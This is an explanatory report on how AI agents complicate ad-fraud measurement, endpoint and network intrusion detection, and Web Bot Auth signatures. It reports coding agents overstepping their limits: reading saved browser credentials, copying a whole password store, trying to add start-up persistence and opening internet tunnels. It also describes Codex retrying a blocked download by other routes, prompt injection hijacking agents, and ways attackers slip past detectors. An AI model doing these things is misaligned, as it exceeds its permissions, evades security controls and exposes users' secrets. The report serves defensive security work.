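Some publishers have already lost money. In late 2025, a mid-sized buyer stopped all its spending on the news site Salon after Integral Ad Science flagged invalid traffic there. Justin Wohl, who works for Salon, told Digiday that a spike in agent visits was the cause and that many of the site's readers were still people. But Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with publishers, had looked for such traffic, found too little to worry about, and called the issue "more fear right now than reality". Use of browsing agents has grown since then.

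Under the industry's rules, an ad impression counts once the ad has loaded and begun to appear, but an agent may read only the page's text. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) therefore tested several abilities separately on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's homepage, including whether agents could find the ads, rank them and use a coupon. Saporta says agents may also inflate click counts when they click the wrong part of a page or meet obstacles while trying to buy.

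When agents do notice ads, they may discount them. Findcraft's *AI Agents Penalise Sponsored Content* summarises a randomised experiment by researchers at Columbia and Yale, in which labelling a product "sponsored" made agents 11–21% less likely to choose it, while labelling it an "overall pick" made them at least 99% more likely to choose it. The experiment used 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a view by an agent could be worth less to the advertiser than a view by a person, even if the agent is acting for a real customer.

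### A campaign with customers' agents and a fraudster's

Suppose a shoe company advertises on two websites. It pays $1 a click and earns $60 on each order before advertising costs. Each site sends it 4,000 clicks from people, 2% of which lead to an order, and 1,000 clicks from agents. On the first site, which reviews shoes, the agents work for readers and 5% of their clicks lead to an order. On the second, the site's owner runs the agents and none of them buys anything.

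| Treatment of agent clicks | Review site | Fraudster's site |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for customers' agents | $5,000 for 130 orders ($38 each) | $4,000 for 80 orders ($50 each) |
| Count all as fraud | $4,000 for 80 orders ($50 each) | $4,000 for 80 orders ($50 each) |
| Count none as fraud | $5,000 for 130 orders ($38 each) | $5,000 for 80 orders ($62.50 each) |

If the measurement firm counts all agent clicks as fraud, it reports 20% invalid traffic on both sites. It also credits both with the same number of orders, because it does not credit sales to invalid clicks. The review site is not paid for clicks that brought in 50 orders, and a cautious advertiser might leave both sites, as the buyer left Salon. If the firm counts no agent clicks as fraud, the advertiser pays the fraudster $1,000 for nothing, but it can at least see from the cost per order that the second site is worse.

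Both mistakes also make the company undervalue a click. With correct counting, the 210 orders earn $12,600 from 9,000 valid clicks, so the company could pay up to $1.40 a click without losing money. It would calculate a limit of $1.20 if it counted all agent clicks as fraud and $1.26 if it counted none. Either way, it would offer too little for clicks from real customers and might lose them to a competitor.

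If the company refuses to pay for agent clicks, it still receives the agents' 50 orders at first, but the review site may stop showing ads to agents that earn it nothing. If a share *s* of agent clicks comes from real customers, the average agent click is worth 0.05 × *s* × $60, or 3*s* dollars. At $1 a click, paying for all of them is better than losing them all if more than a third are genuine. Here half are genuine, but that share would probably fall once fraudsters learned that the company was paying for agent clicks.

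### Ads written for agents

Some advertisers now pay for machine views on purpose. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported in July 2026 that Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers. Time had begun converting its web pages into plain-text copies that AI systems can read more easily. The advertising company Mobian writes the ads as questions and answers about the brand, and each carries a "sponsored content" label. Time sells one ad per page at a premium price. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said the magazine receives more visits from bots than from people on most days.

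Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, argues that an ad that changes what ChatGPT says about a brand could influence all of ChatGPT's users, while an ad shown to a person influences only that person. This depends on the model treating the ad as information. AI companies could penalise pages with such ads if they come to regard them as cloaking, which means showing machines different content from what people see.

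Fraudsters could also exploit ads for AI agents, by faking AI systems instead of people. Time measures AI bot traffic to the page, and a simple program could inflate that number by using a known crawler's name. A publisher can detect the crudest fakes by checking whether a request comes from an address the AI company has published. Even a genuine visit doesn't show that the system used the ad in an answer. Mobian tries to measure this by asking AI search engines the questions in the ad and scoring how they describe the brand, but real users may ask different questions. Digiday's *Ads for AI agents have a measurement problem* reported in August that no measurement standard had caught on and that the IAB was drafting a framework for crediting results to such ads.

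### What could replace the human test

*Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*, an opinion piece in AdExchanger, argues that the term "invalid traffic" is too blunt because it groups trusted agents acting for people with wasteful automation. To tell the two apart, advertisers need evidence that a customer is behind the visit rather than evidence that the visitor is human.

The most direct evidence that an ad worked is a purchase. A startup called OpenAds puts a unique discount code in the ad that an AI system retrieves. If the system passes the code on and the user follows the link, the brand can trace the visit to the ad. Its co-founder, Steven Liss, told Digiday that "the best currency is currency". Sales are harder for a fraudster to produce than clicks.

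Even when advertisers pay only for sales, fraudsters can claim credit for sales they did not cause. The Media Rating Council's list of sophisticated invalid traffic already includes cookie stuffing, which plants false records of earlier visits so that a later sale appears to come from the fraudster's site. A fraudster could also spread a discount code among people who had already decided to buy, order goods with stolen cards, or order goods and return them after the advertiser has paid. Advertisers can delay payment until the return period ends and compare sales between customers who received the ad and customers who did not. But paying only for sales works better for shoes than for cars, which people may buy months after seeing an ad, and it makes the publisher bear the loss when the advertiser's shop is poor.

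The other possibility is that the agent acts for a named principal, an identified person or company. Advertisers would pay for an agent's click if someone trustworthy vouched for the customer behind it. The Media Rating Council already lets firms use logged-in accounts as evidence that traffic is valid, and treats subscriptions as possibly stronger evidence, but it requires firms to keep checking the accounts' activity.

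Knowing the name behind a click does not prove interest in the ad. A fraudster could open many accounts, steal them or pay people to lend theirs, and a real customer could send an agent to click thousands of ads for money. A limit on paid clicks per principal would help. If an account costs $20 a month and each click earns the fraudster $1, a limit of one paid click a day still allows a profit of about $10 a month, while a limit of ten a month causes a $10 loss. The limit would have to apply across all advertisers, or the fraudster could use the same account on each of them. Whoever enforced it would have to recognise the same customer everywhere, and would end up with a record of much of what that customer shops for.

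## Intrusion detection on company computers and networks

A company knows which employee's account each program on its computers runs under, but AI agents make that information less useful. An agent on an employee's laptop usually runs under the employee's account and can open the same files, use the same saved passwords and reach the same internal systems as the employee. The laptop's log therefore records the agent's actions as the employee's.

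Companies use two kinds of detector to find an intruder who has already got in. Endpoint detection is software on each computer that records which programs start, what they start in turn, which files they open and which addresses they contact. It compares this activity with rules that describe what intruders do, and then blocks the action, raises an alert or silently keeps a record. User behaviour analytics gathers logs from many systems and compares each account's activity with its own past. For example, if an accountant's account has only ever used email and the finance system, and it starts copying source code at 3 a.m., the security team gets an alert even though the login was valid and no malicious program ran.

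### Intruders who use ordinary tools

Antivirus products can recognise known malware files, so many intruders avoid using malware. They instead use programs that come with the operating system or administrators already rely on, a practice known as living off the land. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports that 82% of the company's detections in 2025 involved no malware. CrowdStrike sells endpoint detection, and the figure excludes intrusions that its products missed.

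CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with partners in four other countries, explains why these intruders are hard to find. The programs they use carry valid digital signatures, and the intrusion leaves few of the usual traces, such as a known malicious file. An administrator and an intruder may run the same program, so detection has to depend on who ran it, when, on which machine and what happened next. CISA advises companies to record which tools each administrator normally uses, at what hours and on which machines, and to look for departures from that baseline.

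Some of CISA's examples no longer hold where staff use agents. CISA says that "a typical business user will never open a command prompt", but an accountant's agent may open one and run a script when asked to merge forty spreadsheets. CISA also says that the activity of automated tools should be "predictably bounded" by time of day, by machine and by the accounts they can affect. A nightly backup fits that description, but an agent's activity varies with what its user asks for and when.

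Hernández and Lo Prete of the security company Sysdig explain in *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (2026) that conventional monitoring assumes a program's code limits what it can do, so a detector can learn its normal range. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, which change with every task, and in this respect agents are "closer to interactive users than to conventional programs". But when a person and an agent share an account, they also share one baseline, which has the same weakness as a baseline pooled across a whole site.

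When an agent shares an employee's account, analysts also lose a simple check. They could once ask the employee about odd activity, and if the employee knew nothing about it, an intruder was the likely explanation. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) points out that employees are now often unaware of what their own agents did. The analyst first has to find out whether an agent was responsible. The logs may not show why an agent acted, either. In *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026), a SentinelOne executive says that conventional endpoint detection can't see activity inside agent platforms, a gap that SentinelOne sells products to fill.

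### Coding agents that set off intruder alarms

The most detailed account of how agents affect endpoint detection comes from the security company Sophos, which examined seven days of data from its customers' Windows computers in June 2026. It selected the rules that fired on coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, or on programs they had started. It grouped the hits by the attacker goal each rule was written to detect, and counted machines instead of events.

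Of the hits on rules that blocked an action, 56.2% concerned credential access, meaning attempts to obtain passwords and similar secrets, and 28.8% concerned execution, the running of suspicious code. Another 4.1% came from a protection that blocked little-known programs, none of which appeared malicious. Of the hits on rules that only kept a silent record, 38.5% concerned evasion, which covers ways of hiding from security software, and 34.0% concerned command and control, which covers communication with an attacker's server. Sophos attributes this to agents that make network calls, start many other programs and write commands in the style attackers use.

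One rule produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. It fires when a program uses Windows' encryption service to unlock login data saved in a browser. In one example, Claude Code was operating a browser with GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, and the skill unlocked the data as part of that work. Sophos considered this almost certainly benign but still thought the rule should have fired.

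In a second case, Claude Code closed the running browser, started a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows. The user had switched off its permission prompts. Sophos says this activity would have been enough to bring in one of its analysts, but does not say whether it was harmless.

Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows start-up folder, where it would have run each time the user logged in. Intruders do this to keep their access after a restart. Sophos blocked the attempt. The script's name suggested that it belonged to a file-conversion program, but Sophos did not have its contents and could not confirm its purpose.

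In another case, Codex tried to install the programming language Python by downloading it from the official site with a Windows utility meant for managing certificates. Attackers often misuse that utility, so Sophos blocked the download. Codex tried again one second later with a different destination for the file. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, then switched to a second built-in utility, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

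These cases show that the confusion happens, but the percentages are little help in judging how common it is. Sophos does not publish the number of events or machines, so readers cannot calculate how many alarms an agent causes in a day of work. It also does not report how many real attacks set off the same rules in the same week, which is needed to calculate precision. In the percentages, a computer with one hit counts as much as one with a hundred.

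The sample may also be small. After rounding, the three blocking percentages match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73, and the shares of the four credential rules match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. Larger totals would also fit, but percentages from thousands of machines would be unlikely to match such small totals by chance. If the sample is that small, a few teams using the same add-on could account for much of the result. Sophos describes the analysis as a first look at a short period and says the shift "is not large yet".

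### How many of these alarms are real

Fishbein, who works for the security company Intezer, reports that about 73,000 of roughly 16.9 million alerts in its customers' systems, or 0.43%, were related to AI. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer classed 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks without an attacker, and 0.02%, about 15 alerts, as real attacks. None of the attacks came from a company's own agent. Those Fishbein describes were phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI products as bait.

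The 0.02% rate is similar to the share of true attacks among all alerts at the security operations centre that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough because the two studies define attacks differently, but it suggests that agents have so far added to an old problem rather than created a worse one. Intezer sells automated alert handling and made the classifications itself.

The 5.8% matter more than their share suggests. One agent copied every password in a Mac's password store to a temporary file to get the one it needed. Another opened a connection that made the laptop reachable from the internet. The alarms were correct in these cases, even though the agents had legitimate users and nobody meant any harm.

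Neither Sophos nor Fishbein reports a rate of alarms per agent, and many companies couldn't calculate their own because they don't know how many agents they run. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's account of a large US company that had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 running when it switched on agent discovery in August. CrowdStrike presented the example while launching a product for this problem, so the company probably isn't a typical customer.

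### A tunnel on a developer's Mac

Even a full investigation may not settle whether an agent's activity was an attack. Elastic, another security company, reconstructed a Claude Code session that took place on a developer's Mac on 23 July 2026. The user had turned on a setting that reduces permission prompts. During the session:

1. A script started by the agent repeatedly tried a public web address until it responded, then logged in with a username and password and downloaded spending figures.
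2. The agent's session opened a tunnel, a connection through an outside service that lets anyone on the internet reach a program on the laptop without a change to the firewall.
3. It installed small background jobs that macOS starts automatically. One of them checked every minute that the public link still worked.

Each step resembles one in an ordinary intrusion. The repeated attempts look like malware reporting to its operator, and the background jobs provide what attackers call persistence, meaning access that survives a restart. The script's status messages were in Russian, which could lead an analyst to suspect a foreign attacker. Elastic's software had also flagged a second tunnelling program on the same machine as malicious.

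All of it could be innocent. A developer may have built a small dashboard of advertising costs and asked Claude Code to make it available from elsewhere. The tunnel services were free and well known, and the script requested the sort of pages such a dashboard would have. Elastic concluded that its evidence fitted both explanations, and advised analysts in such cases to write down both.

One of Elastic's detection rules, written for AI tools that install persistence, fired on the session's background jobs, but no single rule covered the whole sequence. The analysts had to connect that alert with others, some of them days old and probably false. They still rated the case as serious because a laptop that publishes an internal program to the internet is exposed no matter who set it up.

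### Exempting agents or keeping the alarms

A security team that receives many such alerts will want to exempt known agents from some rules. In its report on the Sophos data, The Hacker News suggests doing this for noisy execution rules, such as those that fire when an agent retries a download. The exemption would cover the agent, the programs it starts, its working folder or downloads from reputable sites.

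An exclusion of this kind also covers an attacker who controls the agent. If hidden text in a code library persuades Claude Code to run a command, the command comes from the real Claude Code on the developer's real account. Endpoint detection can miss such an attack for this reason. The Hacker News mentions a demonstration where researchers used poisoned inputs to make a coding agent run their code. A stricter check on the program's identity would fix the filename exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied, but a hijacked agent would still pass it.

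Security teams have made the mistake before of granting overly broad exceptions for routine activity. CISA reports that its own testers, who break into organisations with permission, often find such exceptions for PsExec, a tool for running programs on other computers. Companies grant them because administrators use PsExec every day, and intruders then use it to move from machine to machine unnoticed.

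The opposite policy is to treat an agent's involvement as a reason for more concern. In February, Elastic (2026) published a rule that marks any alert from its endpoint software as critical, with a risk score of 99, if the program responsible or its direct parent is an AI coding tool. It does so because the alert may be a sign of prompt injection or a malicious add-on. But if 94% of those alerts are noise, as in Intezer's data, the rule would put thousands of false alarms ahead of all other alerts. Fishbein found that one rule at one customer, set off by a developer's agent preparing its workspace, produced 55% of all critical alerts.

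Whether an alarm is worth keeping depends on the cost of checking its alerts and the losses it prevents. If agents at a company set off a rule 40 times a day and an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert, the checks take about 1,200 hours a year and cost $73,000 at $60 an hour. If one alert a year comes from a hijacked agent, the checks are worthwhile only if catching it saves more than $73,000. If a bored analyst would dismiss the real alert half the time, catching it would have to save more than $146,000. A theft of an administrator's passwords could easily cost that much. An oddly formatted command is much weaker evidence of anything so serious, and Sophos has already narrowed a rule, more than five years old, that fired on the way agents format commands.

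This supports the advice from both Sophos and The Hacker News to relax rules about how an agent runs commands but keep rules about passwords and start-up folders. The evidence that low-rated alerts hide attacks is limited. According to Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you*, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents, and nearly 2% of those on endpoints, began with an alert rated low-severity or informational. Since the rest began with higher-rated alerts, a company can probably check low-rated alerts less often if it keeps the serious ones.

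Some measures reduce the noise without an exclusion. A rule can block an action without requiring an analyst to review it, and the main drawback is that an agent such as Codex must find another way to install Python. A company can also run agents in a container or virtual machine, as Fishbein recommends, which keeps them away from the user's passwords and separates their activity from the user's in the logs. Fishbein found that agents running without permission prompts were the largest source of false alarms and the main security risk, so banning that mode would help with both. Developers use it because it saves them time, and some would try to get around the ban.

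Rules can also detect things that neither agents nor people normally do. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote one that fires when any program outside an agent's own family opens the folder where the agent keeps its login tokens. Wider use of agents shouldn't make this rule raise more false alarms, because it doesn't look for the agents themselves.

### Malicious traffic among calls to AI services

An intruder who controls a computer from outside has to send it instructions over the network. Vectra AI's *Cosa si nasconde nel traffico generato dall'intelligenza artificiale* lists signs that defenders have traditionally used to find this traffic, including contact with the same server at intervals, predictable infrastructure and tasks carried out at a human pace. For example, one anomaly in the synthetic test data in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* is a laptop that contacts an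 outside server about every 80 seconds.

Coding agents communicate in much the same way. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded that an agent keeps a connection open to its AI provider, receives an instruction, runs a command on the computer, sends back the result and waits for the next one. Seen from the network, a computer that contacts an outside server and acts on the reply could be a developer's laptop or a machine under an intruder's control.

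In July 2025 Microsoft found malware called SesameOp that received its instructions through OpenAI's Assistants API, which programs use to work with OpenAI's models. Hernández and Lo Prete describe it as the first confirmed case of its kind. A filter that looks for suspicious destinations would not have flagged OpenAI's address, and a company whose staff use OpenAI's services can't simply block it. An intruder who steals an agent's login token could send instructions to malware through the employee's own AI account.

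Vectra AI expects more of this because newer attack tools connect agents to their operators in ways that look like everyday company use of AI. Howarth, in *How to Monitor and Investigate AI Agent Network Traffic*, argues that tools calibrated on human traffic will either miss important activity or bury it in noise. Vectra AI and Plixer, where Howarth works, both sell network monitoring, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than SesameOp.

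Canale and Soulis explain that endpoint detection software, which runs on the computer itself, can identify the program that opened an encrypted connection to an AI service, while a network monitor can detect only the connection. A company could then flag programs that contact an AI service without a reason to, but only if it knows which programs have one. A company that has 18,000 agents but has listed only 300 doesn't know this. Even with a good list, the method would miss an intruder who sends instructions through an approved agent.

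### Machine speed as a sign of attack

Companies have also hoped to recognise AI-driven intruders by their speed. CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Nicole (2026) reports CrowdStrike's later statement that attackers using agents complete whole intrusions in minutes.

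The clearest case is a ransomware attack described in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* by Unit 42, the investigations team at Palo Alto Networks. The attacker used AI agents to break into a company's network with more than 50 known techniques. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents took under ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed about two weeks. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker confirmed using AI.

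But ordinary agents are fast too. In one session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded, a coding agent completed five rounds of instruction and command in 10 seconds and launched programs 64 times, while the developer saw a single reply. As on websites, a speed threshold set for people would flag this session. A higher threshold would miss the attackers, because their agents also wait for a model's reply between steps.

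In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, doubts that speed was ever the right thing to focus on. He points out that the SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and that language models are among the slowest kinds of automation. This is a good argument against treating machine speed as new, but worms repeat a fixed attack, while the agents in Unit 42's case worked through many techniques against several layers of defence. The combination of speed and adaptability was a stronger sign of attack than speed alone until harmless agents, such as the one in the Codex session that Sophos recorded, also became fast and adaptable.

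Speed is still informative on computers where no agent should be running, such as a server that only stores backups. On a developer's laptop, it mainly shortens the time available to respond. Suppose agents trigger 30 alerts at once, only one of them real, and a single analyst checks them in random order, spending five minutes on each. The analyst will finish the real one after about 78 minutes on average, and has a one-in-six chance of finishing it within the 29 minutes that an average intruder needed in 2025. Disconnecting each laptop automatically when an alert arrives would avoid the delay, but in this example it would also cut off up to 29 developers whose agents had done nothing wrong.

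## Cryptographic signatures that identify agents

Unlike a company, which can ask its employees which agents they run, a website can judge its visitors only by what they send. To keep separate baselines for people and agents, it needs labels that attackers can't fake, but most web labels are easy to fake. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, adds a cryptographic signature to each request. A site can then recognise agents from services it trusts and concentrate on the remaining automated visitors. But the signature shows only which service an agent belongs to, so a malicious customer's agent would also have a valid signature.

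### Why names and address lists fail

Anyone can fake the User-Agent header, the line of a request that names the visitor's software. A script that tries stolen passwords can send the name of OpenAI's page fetcher, ChatGPT-User. The header also causes trouble for honest agents, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth. An agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Chrome, may have to name Chromium so that pages display properly, even if its operator wants sites to know it is an agent.

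Many operators therefore publish the network addresses their agents use, and sites check each visitor's address against the list. This works well for companies that own their addresses. An agent on rented cloud servers uses the cloud company's addresses, so a site has little evidence of who is renting them, even if the cloud company publishes its own list. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive, takes specialist knowledge to buy, and may have a bad reputation from earlier users.

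An operator could instead give each site a secret password. It would have to arrange this with every site its agents might visit, and replacing the passwords becomes harder as the number of sites grows.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys. The operator signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one. The steps are:

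1. The operator creates the two keys and publishes the public one in a directory, a small file at a fixed place on its own website.
2. Before the agent sends a request, it signs a short list of facts: the site it is visiting, the address of the directory, the signature's creation and expiry times, an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
3. The agent sends the request with the list and the signature attached.
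4. The site reads the directory's address and fetches the public key, unless it already has a recent copy. A network provider such as Cloudflare can do this, and the checking, on the site's behalf.
5. The site checks that the signature matches the list and the key and has not expired.
6. If so, the site applies whatever rules it has for agents from that directory.

The table explains an example request from the draft, in which a signature covers the site and the directory address.

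| Part of the request | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Request line | GET /path/to/resource | The agent asks for a page |
| Host | origin.example.com | The site it is visiting, which the signature covers |
| Signature-Agent | signer.example.com | Where the operator publishes its public key, which the signature also covers |
| created | 1700000000 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, 14 November 2023) |
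| expires | 1700011111 | About three hours later |
| keyid | ba3e64== | A code calculated from the public key, so that the site can find the right one in the directory |
| tag | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature |
| Signature | abc== | The signature itself, much shorter here than a real one |

This signature covers the site but not the page, so anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to a different request to the same site, even a login attempt, until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. They also recommend that agents that need to limit reuse sign the page's address and the type of request, but the draft doesn't require this. Even a signature that covers both doesn't cover the contents of a form, such as the username and password in a login attempt, unless the agent also signs a hash of them.

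One request can carry several signatures. In an example from an August version of Meunier and Major's draft, Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser to fetch a page. The agent signs the request, and the browser signs both the request and the agent's signature. The site can then tell that the browser forwarded a request from the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

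When a signature check fails, the site can fall back on other evidence. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) describes how requests with expired or faulty signatures go through the company's ordinary bot detection.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone with a key from the named directory signed the listed facts. If a site received well-behaved requests signed with keys from the same directory last month, it has some reason to expect the same today. The operator can replace its keys without losing this history, because the directory's address stays the same.

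The signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether its request is authorised. A fraudster could register a new web domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures within the hour. If sites blocked that key directory, the fraudster could set up another. Meunier and Major accept this limitation because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

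Signatures are more useful for admitting known agents than for catching malicious ones. A site also can't treat a missing signature as suspicious, because most requests have none. Meunier and Major warn that an unsigned request gives no evidence of whether a person or a program sent it.

The limits are partly deliberate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, set up a working group for this project. According to its charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the group will not define a vocabulary for bots' intentions, track their reputations, authenticate the people behind agents, or look for ways to tell unsigned bots from people. Some payment schemes add a registry of approved agents and a signed statement of purpose, but only for shopping.

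### The draft and its users in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The working group's charter called for it to submit its specifications to the body that approves IETF standards by April 2026, and guidance for operators by August. According to IETF records, the group adopted the current draft on 1 September and has not yet submitted it for approval. Early uncertainty about the goal may have contributed to the delay, since the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* slides report that the group had no clear view of the scope of its work at its first meeting.

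The signing scheme is still changing. The September version requires a signed request to name its key directory, which the August version only recommended. It also drops the August recommendation to include a nonce in each signature, though sites may still ask for one. A nonce is a random value that should be used only once, so that a site can recognise a copied signature.

Patton (2025), who works for Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list that the signature scheme might not be secure enough for this purpose. Patton and a colleague proposed tying each signature to one encrypted connection, so that a copied signature would not work on any other. The September draft does not require this.

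Companies began using the protocol before the group had adopted a draft. According to the *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, which makes website-auditing software, OpenAI signs ChatGPT agent's requests, Amazon's remote browser for agents signs by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. CHEQ, which sells protection against bots and fake clicks, reports that Shopify announced support in May 2026 and that Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June. TechWyse, a marketing company, calls Google's use experimental and says that Amazon's web firewall now supports the protocol.

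There appears to be no public count of how many agent sessions carry a signature. The closest figure is Arkose Labs' finding that 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate disclosed no verified identity. The figure covers logins, checkouts and similar pages, so most agents had not adopted signatures where fraud detectors would need them most.

### The cost of declaring an identity

An operator has little reason to identify its agent if sites respond by refusing it. At an IETF meeting, a presentation on reCAPTCHA, Google's bot-detection service, described agents as "guilty by association" with abusive automation. The presenter argued that agents would need special treatment to succeed.

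In October 2026 Chen and colleagues measured how much worse websites treat agents that declare their names, using a system called PARALLAX. It fetched each page under 15 automated or alternative identities and, within a minute or two, several times as an ordinary Chrome browser. The repeated browser visits showed how much the page changed on its own, so PARALLAX counted only larger differences. A simple comparison without this step would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance, about as many as it flagged for AI agents.

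The team started with the 10,000 most popular domains and could make valid comparisons on 4,705 distinct sites. A visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User received the same page as the browser on 74% of these sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%.

The visitor's name caused most of these refusals. All the visitors used the same software and network address, but sites refused those with AI names 18–28% of the time, an unknown research bot 5.7% of the time, and one that called itself Firefox 0.5% of the time. Refusals were less common among less popular sites, where 8–11% refused agents that fetch pages for users.

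Most sites publish robots.txt, a file that lists which bots may visit which pages, but 88% of the refusals of AI fetchers came from sites whose file did not prohibit them. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49% of the measured sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Cloudflare refused ChatGPT-User 27% of the time but the unknown bot less than 1% of the time, which suggests a rule that targets AI bots by name. Sites behind Akamai often refused both, which looks more like a general policy against bots.

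When a program identified itself with AI names, 61% of the refusals it received disappeared once it claimed to be Chrome instead. This gives operators an incentive to lie about their agents. If they do, those agents join the undeclared automated traffic that also contains attacks, and raise the false positive rate of any detector that looks for automation. A site that refuses honest agents by name may therefore make attacks harder to detect.

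Sites accept an agent much more often when they can verify its name. Chen and colleagues took 180 pages that had refused their unverified copy of Anthropic's page fetcher and asked the real fetcher to retrieve them. It retrieved 77% of them. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and the fetcher itself declined to retrieve another 14%, for example because robots.txt disallowed it. This suggests that most of the sites had refused the copy because it couldn't prove it was Anthropic's agent, not because they block that agent.

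The experiment did not test signatures, though. Sites could recognise the real fetcher by its address, which lies in a range that Anthropic publishes, and it ran on different software from the copy. The 77% is based on 180 pages, so it has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and it describes one company's fetcher. The experiment also left out logins and shopping carts, so the result is weak evidence of whether a shop would let a verified agent buy something.

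### How many agents must sign

Signatures could help the million-session site from the discussion of false alarms. On its busier day, 10,000 sessions were malicious and 200,000 came from benign agents, so its automation detector had a precision of only 4.7%. If some benign agents signed their requests, the site could exempt them from the detector and raise fewer false alarms.

| Benign agents that sign | Benign agent sessions flagged | Precision |
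|---|---|---|
| None | 190,000 | 4.7% |
| 50% | 95,000 | 8.8% |
| 90% | 19,000 | 29.3% |
| 99% | 1,900 | 61.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 70.6% |

If 90% of benign agents sign, the 20,000 unsigned agent sessions still produce twice as many alerts as the attacks do. About 97% would have to sign for half of the alerts to be genuine. At 99%, precision returns to its level before agents became common, when only 1,000 benign agent sessions a day reached the site. If only 2.3% signed, as Arkose's figure suggests, precision would rise from 4.7% to 4.8%.

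So signatures would improve this detector only slightly in the early years of adoption. A site could benefit sooner if it dealt with a few large platforms that all signed their requests, or if its detector also used evidence besides automation.

These figures also hold only if no malicious agent obtains a signature the site trusts. Suppose 99% of benign agents and 10% of malicious ones sign. Precision falls only slightly, from 61.9% to 59.4%, because the detector still flags most of the malicious agents that don't sign, but the detection rate drops from 95% to 85.5%. If half of the malicious agents sign, precision is still 44.8%, although the detector misses more than half of the attacks. An analyst who judged the system by its precision could easily overlook these missed attacks.

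Exempting signed agents gives attackers a reason to get signatures, so more of them probably would. The site can reduce this risk by using the signature as a label instead of a reason for exemption. On the site with separate baselines, a false declaration raised an attacker's limit from 10 requests a minute to 85. If the higher limit applied only to agents with a trusted signature, attackers could no longer get it by lying, though those with a trusted signature would still get it.

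### Stolen keys and careless checks

The simplest way to get a trusted signature is to steal a private key. Meunier and Major's draft has no way to revoke one. The operator can remove the public key from its directory, but a site that stored a copy will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it refreshes that copy. The directory in the draft's example lets sites keep their copies for a day, so a site that refreshed just before the operator removed the key could trust the thief for almost another day, or longer if its next refresh was late. Shorter storage times would reduce the danger, but sites would have to fetch keys more often.

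An attacker might be able to impersonate an agent without stealing its private key if a site keeps every public key it has fetched in a single list. The attacker publishes a public key on an ordinary domain and visits the site once, so the site adds the key to its list. The attacker then sends a request that names OpenAI's directory but is signed with the attacker's own key. The site finds the key in its list, confirms that the signature is valid and attributes the request to OpenAI. OpenAI can't detect or stop this because the site never consults OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up each key together with the directory it came from.

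Sites also take a risk when they fetch a directory, because the visitor chooses the address. An attacker could name an address inside the site's network and use the site's server to reach a system closed to outsiders. Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse such addresses and to limit both the size of the files they fetch and how long they wait for them.

Agents that run on customers' own computers have a more basic problem with keys. If every copy of a browser extension contained the same private key, anyone could install the extension and try to extract the key. If each customer had a separate key, sites could use it to track that customer across the web, and Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individuals for this reason. The operator could keep one key on its server and sign every request there, but it would learn which sites its customers visited. Anonymous credentials are one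 attempt to avoid these problems.

### Platforms that sign for every customer

An attacker can also open an account with a platform that signs requests for its customers. Lee's *The age of agents* describes the "signed agents" category that Cloudflare created for such platforms in August 2025. A user directs the agent, and the platform that provides its browser signs the requests. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the company Block. Cloudflare's own remote browser also joined. Lee contrasts signed agents with crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot, which work only for the company that runs them.

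A crawler's signature identifies the company responsible for its conduct, but a platform's signature may cover thousands of customers with different purposes. Cloudflare marks this difference in its public directory by listing each bot's access as "direct" if the operator controls the bot and "intermediary" if end users can control it. Xu and Li add that a customer may not be using a language model at all, since an ordinary script can work behind an authenticated agent identity.

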